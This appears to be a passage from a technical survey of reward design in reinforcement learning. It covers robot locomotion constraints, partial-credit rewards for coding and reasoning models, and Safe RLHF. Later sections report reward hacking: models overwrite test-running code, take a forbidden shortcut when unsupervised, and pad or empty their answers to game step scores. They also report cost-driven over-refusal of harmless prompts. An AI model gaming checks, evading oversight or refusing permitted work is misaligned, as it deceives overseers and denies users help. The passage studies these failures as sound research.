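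Within the limits $\delta$ is zero, so the method, unlike the distance penalty, doesn't penalise a permitted close approach. But the formula has no cost limit, so a designer who will accept violations at 1% of steps can't enter that number and has to adjust the caps $p_i^{\max}$ and measure the result. Because $\delta$ takes only the largest term, a second, smaller violation at the same step doesn't increase the penalty.

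Chane-Sane and colleagues set the cap to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for excessive foot forces. For all other violations, the cap started at 0.05 and rose to 0.25 during training, which left the robot room to explore early on.

### Stairs, a slope and a platform

Chane-Sane and colleagues used Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 joints. They first compared methods in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs per method.

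| Method | Reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard termination at any violation | 0 | – |
| Graded termination, every cap at 1 | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, a penalty method | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

In the second row, $\delta$ still grew with the size of the violation, yet the robot learned nothing. A graded signal was therefore not enough, and the low caps seem to have been essential. The comparison with N-P3O is harder to interpret. N-P3O struggled to converge with the full set of constraints, so the researchers turned two of them into rewards for that method.

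They then trained policies for rough terrain, which took about 10 hours on one graphics processor, and ran them on the real robot. The course had stairs, a slope and a platform 24 centimetres high, about the height of the robot's body. The table gives success rates over 40 attempts per obstacle.

| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
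| Walking speed as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| Walking speed as a constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Style rules always on | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

The style rules include keeping the body level, which a robot can't do while it climbs. The first two versions applied these rules only on flat ground.

The robot in the first row often did not attempt to climb the stairs sideways, since an attempt would put its future reward at risk. In the second row, failing to follow the commanded speed was also a violation, so staying off the stairs reduced future reward too. That robot succeeded twice as often on the sideways stairs but spent more time above the torque limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that it was more likely to explore unsafe behaviour.

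### When the agent wants the episode to end

Losing future reward penalizes the agent only if the total future reward is positive. If 50 steps remain and each gives a reward of −0.1, ending the episode raises the agent's return by 5, so it learns to fail early. Graded termination has the same problem because it scales the future return from $V$ to $(1-\delta)V$. If $V=-5$ and $\delta=0.25$, a violation raises the return by 1.25, and a worse violation raises it more.

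*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found a local optimum of this kind in a simulated pendulum task and argued that earlier work had understated the danger. The incentive can also make a poor algorithm look good. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tests in which an agent can either move back and forth between two states or end the episode by leaving. Each step earns −1 in the first test and +1 in the second. An algorithm that wrongly gives every state a negative reward does well on the first test and badly on the second.

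Designers sometimes want the agent to finish early. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) used negative rewards for a landing task because its episodes usually ended in success.

Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that the reward is never negative, so that losing future reward can't benefit the agent. They say this loses no generality for any reward with a lower bound, presumably because a designer can add a constant to it. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same termination formula, adds 0.5 at every step and raises any total that is still negative to zero. Totals of −0.3 and −2 therefore both become 0, and the agent gets the same reward for a poor step as for a terrible one.

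Adding a constant to the reward also changes the problem when episodes can terminate, because only an agent that survives keeps collecting it. If episodes never end, every policy collects the same extra amount and the best policy stays the same. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a constant $\kappa$ adds exactly $\kappa$ times the probability of survival to the normalised objective. The constant therefore penalises violations, even if the designer chose it only to avoid negative rewards.

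If the constant is too large, the agent may do nothing else but survive. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step for staying up and another 0.5 for walking, with a discount factor of 0.99. Standing still forever is worth 50. If walking carries a risk $q$ of falling at each step, it is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99\,(1-q)},$$

which is more than 50 only if $q$ is below about 1%. A beginner that falls more often than that does better to stand. With a survival bonus of 0.1, walking is worthwhile up to a risk of about 5% per step.

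*Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid to ride a wheeled board with one foot and push with the other. It used plain hard terminations, ending an episode when, for example, the foot on the board slipped by more than 5 centimetres or the robot put both feet on the board. All three training runs learned to ride. Each started with a policy that could already walk and with the robot in a valid stance, which may explain why hard termination didn't block learning as it had on Solo-12.

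The slowest of these runs, at 0.19 metres per second, had the longest episodes and the highest total reward, 352. The fastest, at 0.36 metres per second, scored 306. Episodes also ended when the board went out of bounds, at a distance of 1.4 metres, so good riding could cut off the reward just as a mistake did. The fastest run went out of bounds most often.

The way software handles the end of an episode can also create an incentive to avoid stops. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned a simulated lunar lander while a supervisor could trigger an emergency stop. In one test they gave no penalty for a stop, so the lander should have kept its original behaviour. But the software treated each stop as the true end of the episode, with no future value after it. The lander learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success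 rate collapsed. To fix this, they end the recording at the stop but keep the critic's estimate of the value that would have followed. If the next state is worth 20, the critic then learns a value of 19.8 for the step before the stop instead of 0.

Even when the sign is right, lost reward differs from a cost budget because an agent can lose at most all of its future reward, while its total cost can keep growing. Milosevic and colleagues give a two-state example in which the survival measure stays fixed while the total cost becomes arbitrarily large. On CarButton, a Safety Gymnasium task with a cost budget, one of their algorithms either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward, depending on how strongly violations reduced survival. They also state that the method gives no hard guarantee for any single action.

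### A cost of 1 for a fall

*SafeExplorer* tests CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with a true terminal cost, using the limit of 0.05 falls per episode from the first section. The simulated robots are HalfCheetah, Ant and Unitree's four-legged Go1.

The proposed method uses a second, previously trained controller for recovery. It takes over whenever the robot's height and tilt leave a safe region, and keeps control until the robot is stable again. The main policy learns from the steps it controlled and imitates successful recoveries. The table shows the average number of falls per training run, over ten runs. The last row adds the falls from training the recovery controller.

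| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a cost | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| Recovery method | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Recovery method with pretraining | 183 | 18,589 | 6,299 |

On HalfCheetah, the terminal cost was enough for both constrained algorithms to meet the limit, with fewer than 0.01 falls per episode at the end of training. However, they earned less reward (2,768 for CPO and 2,743 for PPO-Lagrangian) than the recovery method (3,855).

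On the other two robots, neither algorithm met the limit. At the end of training on Ant, CPO fell in 10% of episodes and PPO-Lagrangian in 33%. CPO's reward was 1,153 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 1,530, compared with 2,698 for the recovery method. On Go1, PPO-Lagrangian fell in 38% of episodes and CPO in 96%, and CPO's reward was about a tenth of that of PPO trained without a cost.

*SafeExplorer* rules out poor tuning and attributes these failures to the way constrained algorithms work, penalising a fall only after it happens. But both algorithms ran largely on their software's default settings, and the tuning tests covered only other baselines. The results therefore show only that a terminal cost failed on these robots with largely default settings.

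The recovery method also had much more training. All methods trained for 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million on Go1, but the recovery controllers needed another 5, 3 and 10 million steps of pretraining, respectively. If all the falls from pretraining count towards a single training run, the recovery method fell more often than both constrained algorithms on HalfCheetah and Ant, and less often only on Go1. If 40 runs share one controller, the total on Ant drops to about 1,300 falls per run. That is still above CPO's 838, but the recovery method earned more than twice the reward.

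The comparison uses the number of falls before reaching a target reward, rather than the number of steps. On HalfCheetah, with an easy target of 2,400, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in all ten runs after about one fall each, while the recovery method succeeded in nine after about eight. On Ant, with a target of 2,250, the recovery method succeeded in all ten runs after about 24 falls, not counting those in pretraining, while neither constrained algorithm succeeded in any run.

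### A more frequent cost that allowed more falls

The researchers also gave the constrained algorithms a denser cost of 1 for every step outside the safe region, with a limit of 5 per episode. On Ant, both algorithms met this limit but fell more often than before and earned less reward. CPO fell at least 11,119 times, up from 838, and PPO-Lagrangian fell at least 8,384 times, up from 3,586.

The shape of the region may explain this. For an upright Ant, the safe region extends down to a height of 0.35, and the robot counts as fallen once its height drops to 0.30. A robot that collapses quickly may spend only a step or two between those heights before the fall stops further costs, just as it stops further negative rewards. It can therefore fall in every episode and stay within the cost limit of 5. A robot that struggles outside the region for 100 steps without falling has a cost of 100.

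The mismatch is worse on Go1. The safe region allows a level robot to sink from its normal height of 0.30 to 0.15, but the robot counts as fallen at 0.22. A robot that sinks straight down can therefore fall without leaving the safe region. Neither algorithm met the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose to 4,498, but its robot still fell at least 10,208 times, and CPO's fell at least 66,747 times.

### The reward on the last step

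The three simulators also differ in the reward they give on the step when the robot falls, which is part of the penalty for falling.

| Simulator | Reward on the step of a fall |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Includes a penalty of −1 |
| Go1 | 0 |
| Ant | Includes the usual survival bonus of +1, minus costs for effort and contact |

These amounts hardly matter for a robot that already runs well. The recovery method's final policy on HalfCheetah receives a reward of about 3.9 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it can lose nearly 400 in future reward by falling, and the −1 adds almost nothing. Early in training the −1 can matter, because returns on HalfCheetah can be negative. The penalty makes falling worse than continuing if the rest of the run is worth −0.5, but not if it is worth −5.

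On Go1, falling can never be advantageous in this way, because the simulator sets every negative reward to zero. On Ant, a fall brings no penalty on the step when it happens, so the robot loses only the reward it would have earned later. That loss is substantial even for a robot that doesn't walk, because the survival bonus gives it about 1,000 for standing still through a full episode of 1,000 steps. PPO without a cost ended at 259, well below that. CPO's 1,153 is only slightly above it, and since its robot stayed up in 90% of episodes, most of that reward must have come from the survival bonus rather than from walking.

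## Coding and reasoning models: pass-or-fail rewards against partial credit

A language model learning to repair software or solve mathematics problems usually gets its score after the attempt is over. A program tests the finished code, or compares the final answer with the correct one, and returns an outcome reward of 1 or 0. An attempt can involve dozens of commands, and the model gets one number for all of them, just as a robot gets one terminal cost for all the steps of a run. Designers can add detail by giving partial credit at the end, measuring progress after every command, or having a second model score each step of the reasoning.

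### Attempts compared with one another

A common training method for these models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), needs no critic. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares the reward $R_i$ of each attempt with the group's average:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)+\epsilon}.$$

Here std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if $\hat A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

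Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

If the model solves a task with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. On hard tasks that is most of the time:

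| Chance of solving the task | All fail, 8 attempts | All fail, 16 attempts | All fail, 24 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 79% |

One success in a group of eight helps only a little, because the seven failures all receive the same negative advantage, whether they nearly succeeded or made no progress.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, measured the problem on a task in which an agent must rebuild a clean sales database from six months of messy retail files. A model with 27 billion parameters made eight attempts at each of 12 versions of the task before training, and eight more at each after training. All 192 attempts, in 24 groups of eight, scored zero.

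That zero covers very different failures. In one of the trained model's groups, the model submitted an incomplete database in two attempts, ran out of room for text in five, and in one built the complete database but never issued the command to submit it. The figure comes from a single kind of task. Every attempt failed, including the trained model's 96, so training had not made this task solvable within the limits on text and commands.

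### A progress score computed from the answer

Rewarding partial progress requires a way to check unfinished solutions. Hu and colleagues built 1,170 tasks that allow this by working backwards from the correct data. For each task, a program generates the data, such as a shop's customers, products and sales, writes them to files, and then damages the files in known ways. The agent sees only the damaged files, but the scoring program can check every intermediate result against the original data.

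Each task has a list of milestones $v$ with weights $w_v$ that add up to 1. After every turn, the software computes the progress score of the agent's files $s$:

$$\Phi(s)=\sum_v w_v\,\tilde c_v(s).$$

The credit $\tilde c_v$, between 0 and 1, is the lowest score among the milestone and everything it depends on, so correct monthly totals built on a wrong sales table get no credit. At each turn, the agent receives $\lambda$ times the change in its progress $\Phi$, with $\lambda=0.25$, plus 1 if it submits a correct solution. Raising its progress from 0.26 to 0.69 gives it about 0.11, which it loses if it then overwrites the good table with a bad one. It therefore can't collect the reward twice by going back and forth, as the bicycle agent did. In all 24 groups from the retail task, the attempts ended with different progress scores, so every group would have provided a training signal.

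Hu and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward and tested it on 18 tasks from a separate benchmark, with five attempts at each task. Each attempt was scored from 0 to 1.

| Training reward | Mean score | Mean of best scores in five attempts | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 | – |
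| Pass or fail only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 | 16.7 |
| Pass or fail, plus change in progress | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 | 9.0 |
| Pass or fail, plus level of progress | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 | 9.7 |

Training on pass or fail alone produced no measurable improvement. The progress reward raised the mean score by 0.04, but the difference in solved tasks is two against one, and every run used the same random seed. The saving in computing time is more convincing, since a step took almost twice as long under the pass-or-fail reward. This is presumably because the software discards groups whose attempts all score the same and draws new ones until it has eight useful groups.

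In the last row, the agent is rewarded at every turn for how far along it is, even if it has just made no progress. The mean score was the same, but attempts became longer, as they did with the small per-step bonuses in the key-and-door puzzle, and more of them ran out of room before submitting.

The same recipe raised the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate per attempt from 12% to 16% on the 18 tasks, and from 4% to 10% on a harder set. Both comparisons are with the untrained model, so they don't separate the effect of the dense reward from that of the new training tasks.

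### What progress credit does to the goal

Over a whole attempt the changes in progress add up, and since $\Phi$ starts at zero, the total reward is

$$R=\mathbf 1[\text{pass}]+\lambda\,\Phi(s_T),$$

where $s_T$ is the final state of the files. Setting the last potential to zero would protect the best policy, but every failed attempt would then have the same total, and an all-fail group would again teach nothing. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the end potential and accept that they are training on a somewhat different goal.

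For single attempts the order is safe. Any pass earns 1.25 and any failure at most 0.25. Averages over many attempts are another matter. A policy that passes with probability $p$, and whose failures end with average progress $\bar\Phi$, has an expected reward of

$$p\,(1+\lambda)+\lambda\,(1-p)\,\bar\Phi.$$

Take a policy that passes with probability $p_1$ and a better one that passes with probability $p_2$. The worse policy gains most if its failures all end just short of complete and the better policy's failures all end with nothing. It then scores higher when

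$$p_1(1+\lambda)+\lambda(1-p_1)>p_2(1+\lambda),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_2-p_1<\frac{\lambda\,(1-p_1)}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.25$ the right-hand side is $0.2\,(1-p_1)$. A policy with a lower true success rate can score higher under the shaped goal only if the gap in success rates is less than 0.2. If the worse policy passes half the time, this limit falls to 0.1.

A bound of 0.2 is large for hard tasks because it would let training favour a policy that never succeeds over one that succeeds 19% of the time, and the models in these experiments started out solving 12% or less. Training could also favour the less successful policy in less extreme cases. Suppose one policy passes 5% of the time and its failures stop at a progress of 0.69, while another policy's failures stop at 0.26. The first has an expected reward of 0.226, and the second needs a success rate above 13.6% to earn more.

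A smaller weight tightens the bound, to just under 0.05 for $\lambda=0.05$, but it makes no difference in an all-fail group. Every reward there is $\lambda$ times progress, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$, so progress is the whole objective. Hu and colleagues argue that this is safe only because their score measures exact progress towards a known answer. They accept a task only if 14 attempts to game the score all earn zero, and the code that measures progress shares nothing with the code that checks for a pass. The model trained on progress solved no fewer tasks than the one trained on the pass-or-fail reward, so there is no sign that the reversal did harm.

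### Counting tests at the end

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave partial credit only at the end of each attempt. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work at a computer's command line, on 15,000 tasks that each come with a set of automatic checks. The reward is the number of checks passed, divided by 20. They call it a dense process reward, but it is dense only in the values it can take. Single turns earn no reward, so a critic has to divide the credit among them.

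The divisor is the same for every task, although a typical task has only four checks and the largest has about 35. Passing 10 of 20 checks therefore earns 0.5, while passing two of four earns 0.1. Yang and colleagues chose a fixed divisor because harder tasks in their collection have more checks, so the number passed roughly reflects how much work the agent has done.

The reward includes no bonus for a complete solution, so it protects the goal less than the reward in the retail example does. On a task with 20 checks, a policy that always passes 19 earns 0.95 and never solves the task. A policy that passes all 20 in nine attempts out of ten, and none in the tenth, earns 0.90 on average, even though it solves the task 90% of the time. This is an extreme case, because real failed attempts usually pass some checks, but the reward formula allows it.

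Reinforcement learning raised the model's solve rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 49.4% to 64.0%. An earlier run with a pass-or-fail reward went from 43.8% to 47.2%. But the two runs also used different tasks and starting models, and the critic had a head start only in the later run. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no matched comparison of the two rewards.

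Attempts also grew longer. The reward includes no penalty for time, so another command is worth trying whenever it might pass another check. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew uncontrollably, and Yang and colleagues tried several adjustments for length. One was a penalty added to the reward, after which the number of turns grew beyond 50. In the run with the large model, the average rose from about 10 turns to 21 and then levelled off, while the success rate kept rising.

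The finished model averaged 94 turns per task on the benchmark, up from 32 before reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 58% to 78% on tasks of medium difficulty, but only from 30% to 33% on the hardest. Some of the extra turns were evidently useful, but others may have been padding or the result of forgetting. In one run, nearly all of the agent's attempts to summarise its own history failed, so it repeated finished work and the average rose from 22 turns to 30. Whatever the mix of causes, a designer can't avoid an incentive to prolong episodes simply by giving the reward at the end.

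Yang and colleagues also tried GRPO with the same tasks and reward. It solved 51.7% of the benchmark after both 10 and 20 training steps, while the run with a critic had reached 56.2% after 10. One of their three explanations is that all attempts in some groups score the same. That is a little surprising, since a reward that counts checks should produce different scores within many of those groups, as progress scores did in the retail task. The other two explanations seem at least as likely. GRPO gives a whole attempt one advantage, however long the attempt, and it makes several attempts at each task, so a batch of the same size covers fewer tasks.

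### The same loophole under both rewards

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* counted how often the model cheated under all-or-nothing scores and under credit proportional to the number of tests passed, which neither of the previous two projects did. It used programming problems with a loophole that lets the model overwrite the function that runs the tests.

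With partial credit, hacking took over slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model took no longer to find its first hack, but hacking then spread more slowly, which the paper attributes to a smaller advantage for the first 50 hacks. For example, suppose one attempt in a group of eight cheats and scores 1. If the other seven fail and score 0, the cheating attempt's advantage is 2.65. If they earn partial credit of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, its advantage falls to 2.15. The cheating attempt still has the highest score in its group, so training still reinforces it, but a little less strongly.

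By the end of training the level of hacking was about the same, and models trained with partial credit solved slightly more problems honestly.

This result counts against the view that dense rewards are riskier, and equally against the opposite view, which the paper set out to examine, that they leave less room for cheating. Overwriting the tests earns full marks under either version, so partial credit neither created a loophole nor removed one. In the boat and bicycle examples, by contrast, an agent could collect the frequent reward without finishing the race or the ride, while a reward for finishing would have given it nothing for the same behavior.

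The result is decent evidence that finer scoring of the same tests is not dangerous in itself. How far it generalizes is unclear, because it concerns one loophole and both versions of the reward came at the end of the attempt. It provides little evidence about rewards for single steps, where someone has to decide what a good step is.

### Scores for every step of the reasoning

In mathematics, another neural network often assigns the partial credit. This network, called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution, so the model being trained gets feedback throughout its reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this while developing R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, but gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define where one step ends and the next begins, and to judge whether an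 intermediate step is correct. A learned step score also leads to reward hacking, and the scoring model needs retraining to keep up.

DeepSeek based rewards on fixed rules, such as matching the final answer or running the code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, DeepSeek did add learned scores for human preferences in a later training stage, once the model's reasoning was well established.

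Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, put much of the blame on how training combines the step scores. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up. If most harmless steps get a positive score, the model can raise its total by writing more of them. Cheng and colleagues propose to judge a solution by its worst step. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Some invented scores show the difference:

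| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Solution with one mistake | 0.9, 0.8, −0.5, 0.6 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| The same mistake and three harmless remarks | 0.9, 0.8, −0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| One harmless remark and nothing else | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The padded wrong solution beats the correct one under the sum but not under the minimum. The minimum also suits proofs and safety rules, because one bad step is enough to invalidate a proof or violate a rule. The progress score in the retail task also uses a minimum, capping each milestone's score at that of the weakest milestone it depends on.

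Cheng and colleagues reweight the step scores so that nearly all the weight falls on the lowest one. Every step up to and including the worst then has a return of roughly the worst step's score, and later steps have returns close to zero. They leave the rest of the training code unchanged.

The researchers tested both the sum and the minimum of the step scores on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. The model had learned to write the introductory thinking, which scored well, and to skip the solution, where it might make mistakes. By step 80, its average over five tests had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, the average rose to 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from a reward for correct final answers alone. On one of the tests, models trained with step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many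 training steps as models rewarded only for final answers.

The last row of the table shows that the minimum gives the model no reason to pad its answer, but also no reason to solve the problem. At training step 270, the step scores were still climbing while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scoring model reads from left to right, so when it scores a harmless opening, it can't take into account that no solution follows. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the model, so a designer who relies on step scores needs an independent test to know when to stop training.

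Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems, about 800 of 8,000, kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the five tests, a school competition on which the score rose from 60% to 82.5%, while the average on the other four rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. Two other base models gained 2 to 3 points over training on step scores alone. The stability is probably the more dependable benefit, since a few hundred outcome checks were enough to prevent the empty replies.

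The outcome check also misses some failures. In a further run that combined step scores with answer checking, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The checker marked them correct, and neither signal penalized the repetition. Accuracy collapsed within five training steps.

### Finer credit for an exploit

If one score for a whole attempt is too blunt, a natural remedy is to identify which actions earned it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this on small grid puzzles from an older set designed to study safety, which a language model reads as text. Some puzzles have both a visible reward, which the model trains on, and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted.

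Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train models of four sizes on puzzles with a visible reward and a hidden score. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest way to the goal crosses a forbidden square. The visible reward penalizes the crossing only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always penalizes it. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, while the smallest stayed near zero on the hidden score. In Boat Race, the model should complete laps of a track, but it can also collect reward by stepping on and off a single arrow tile. The two largest models settled on this trick, with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero.

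Çağatan and Zhao then replaced GRPO with GiGPO, a variant that also compares different actions taken from the same position, so that a good move in a bad attempt can still get credit. The results didn't change on Absent Supervisor or on Island Navigation, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a goal without walking into water. On the island, smaller models kept heading for the water, because every step takes a point off the score and drowning early stops the deductions. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models never try the safe route, so GiGPO has no good action to credit.

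That explains the island, where visible and hidden scores are the same and the goal would have given far more reward than the water, but it seems incomplete for the other two puzzles. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more visible reward than the detour, so perfect credit assignment would teach the model to take it. In Boat Race, a much larger model completed laps without any training and got a hidden score of 48. Its visible reward was 24, barely above the 22 that the arrow trick earned, so a model that had tried both would have had little reason to choose the laps.

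Çağatan and Zhao also tried to widen the search by adding an instruction to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first, but once it found the shortcut, it settled on the same unsafe route as before.

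## Safety costs scored on a whole answer or a whole robot run

Developers also use end-of-attempt scores to make language models less harmful. A second model scores the finished answer for harm with a single number, and developers train the language model to keep that number under a limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) was the first paper to combine constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores.

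A single preference between two answers mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a complete answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and label each answer as safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. $C$ is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

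Dai and colleagues wanted $C\le 0$ for every answer, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost and used a Lagrange multiplier to set how heavily harm was penalized. Because costs can be negative here, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose harmful answers score 5 and harmless ones −5. A limit of 0 then allows half the answers to be harmful, and a limit of −3 allows one in five. Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two.

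"Safe RLHF" started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. The safety constraint wasn't the only cause, since before the second and third rounds the researchers also looked for prompts that drew harmful answers from the model and added them to its training.

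They also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than the moving multiplier.

### How one number reaches separate words

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. In Safe RLHF, every token has a harm cost of 0 except the last, which has the cost of the whole answer. A critic estimates the final cost from the text so far, and the training algorithm uses changes in that estimate to identify which tokens to discourage.

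One early version of the model refused to name an ideal murder weapon and then described several. With invented estimates, the critic might divide the blame like this:

| Part of the answer | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | −1 | −4 | −3 |
| Begins to answer anyway | −4 | 1 | +5 |
| Describes weapons | 1 | 3 (final cost) | +2 |

The changes add up to 4, the difference between the final cost and the first estimate. Training on these changes alone would encourage the refusal and discourage what followed, even though the answer as a whole was harmful. The algorithm blends each change with later ones, so it also assigns some of the cost to the refusal.

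There is also a dense term. At each token, the model pays for drifting away from the model it started from. Dai and colleagues put half of this charge in the reward and half in the cost. If $k_t$ is the drift term (negative when the new model favours a token more than the old one did) and $\beta$ its weight, the combined signal is

$$\frac{\big(r_t+\tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t\big)-\lambda\big(c_t-\tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t\big)}{1+\lambda}=\frac{r_t-\lambda c_t}{1+\lambda}+\frac{\beta}{2}k_t.$$

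The drift term therefore keeps the same weight however large the penalty for harm becomes. But it changes the objective, because the best policy must now stay fairly close to the old model.

### Refusing as a cheap way to lower the cost

A refusal is harmless in reply to almost any prompt, so a model can lower its average cost by refusing more often, without learning which answers do harm. A negative limit can force it to refuse prompts it could have answered harmlessly. Suppose a helpful, harmless answer scores −2, a refusal scores −6 and the limit is −3. A model that gives a helpful, harmless answer to every prompt averages −2, which is over the limit, and it has to refuse a quarter of the prompts to comply.

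A cost model that reacts to alarming words adds to the incentive. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labelled answers. The model flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. In a separate example, it flagged a reply telling a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick.

These counts imply an accuracy of 58%, but Dai and colleagues measured between 85% and 96% for their cost models. A different cut-off or different test data may explain part of the gap. The trained Safe RLHF model also refused much less than we would expect from its cost model's errors. On 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, human reviewers counted 221 correct non-refusals for the Safe RLHF model and 225 for Pandit and colleagues' own model. The Safe RLHF model may refuse less because the multiplier falls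 once the average cost is within the limit, which reduces the pressure to refuse.

When Pandit and colleagues fixed the penalty weight at 30, every answer scored as safe, including answers to jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model past its safety training). But many answers became much less helpful. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, more than half of the jailbreak answers stayed unsafe. They used a weight of 20 for their main model.

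Developers can also penalise refusals directly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages two scores for answers to harmless prompts, one from a reward model for helpfulness and one from a language model that rates refusals from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (an answer that refuses even safe, related requests). The method requires knowing beforehand which prompts are harmless.

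### A fixed penalty that starts at the limit

Pandit and colleagues replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\big(J_C(\pi)-d,\;0\big).$$

This avoids a weakness of ordinary fixed penalties. In the room example, where the shortcut earns 200 and the detour 80, no ordinary penalty made the robot break the rule in exactly one run out of twenty. If it takes the shortcut with probability $p$ and the limit is 0.05, the new objective is

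$$80+120\,p-\lambda\max(p-0.05,\;0).$$

For any $\lambda$ above 120, the best choice is $p=0.05$. The designer still has to choose a large enough penalty, but overshooting no longer changes the best policy.

They prove that if rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ and earns at least as much as the best policy within it. The proof also requires nonnegative rewards. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the same argument requires twice the penalty weight. The guarantee can be weak at the weight of 20 used in training. For example, with rewards of up to 10, $\epsilon$ is 0.5, while costs range only from 0 to 1.

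Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". The software compares the average cost of each training batch with a limit. If harmful answers cost 1, harmless ones cost 0 and the limit is 0.4, a batch in which 40% of the answers are harmful gets no penalty. Pandit and colleagues argue that a limit on every possible answer would make training brittle by making it depend on the single worst answer.

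Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers people had labelled safe or unsafe, without comparisons. They argue that comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero merely because another answer is safer, and that this gets worse with more answers per prompt, since five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels. However, in Dai and colleagues' formula, each comparison includes both answers' labels, so the label terms increase with the number of comparisons. With that weighting, the safe answer in Pandit and colleagues' example gets a cost of about −0.45 instead of +0.1. The false alarms they measured are better evidence against the old cost model than this argument is.

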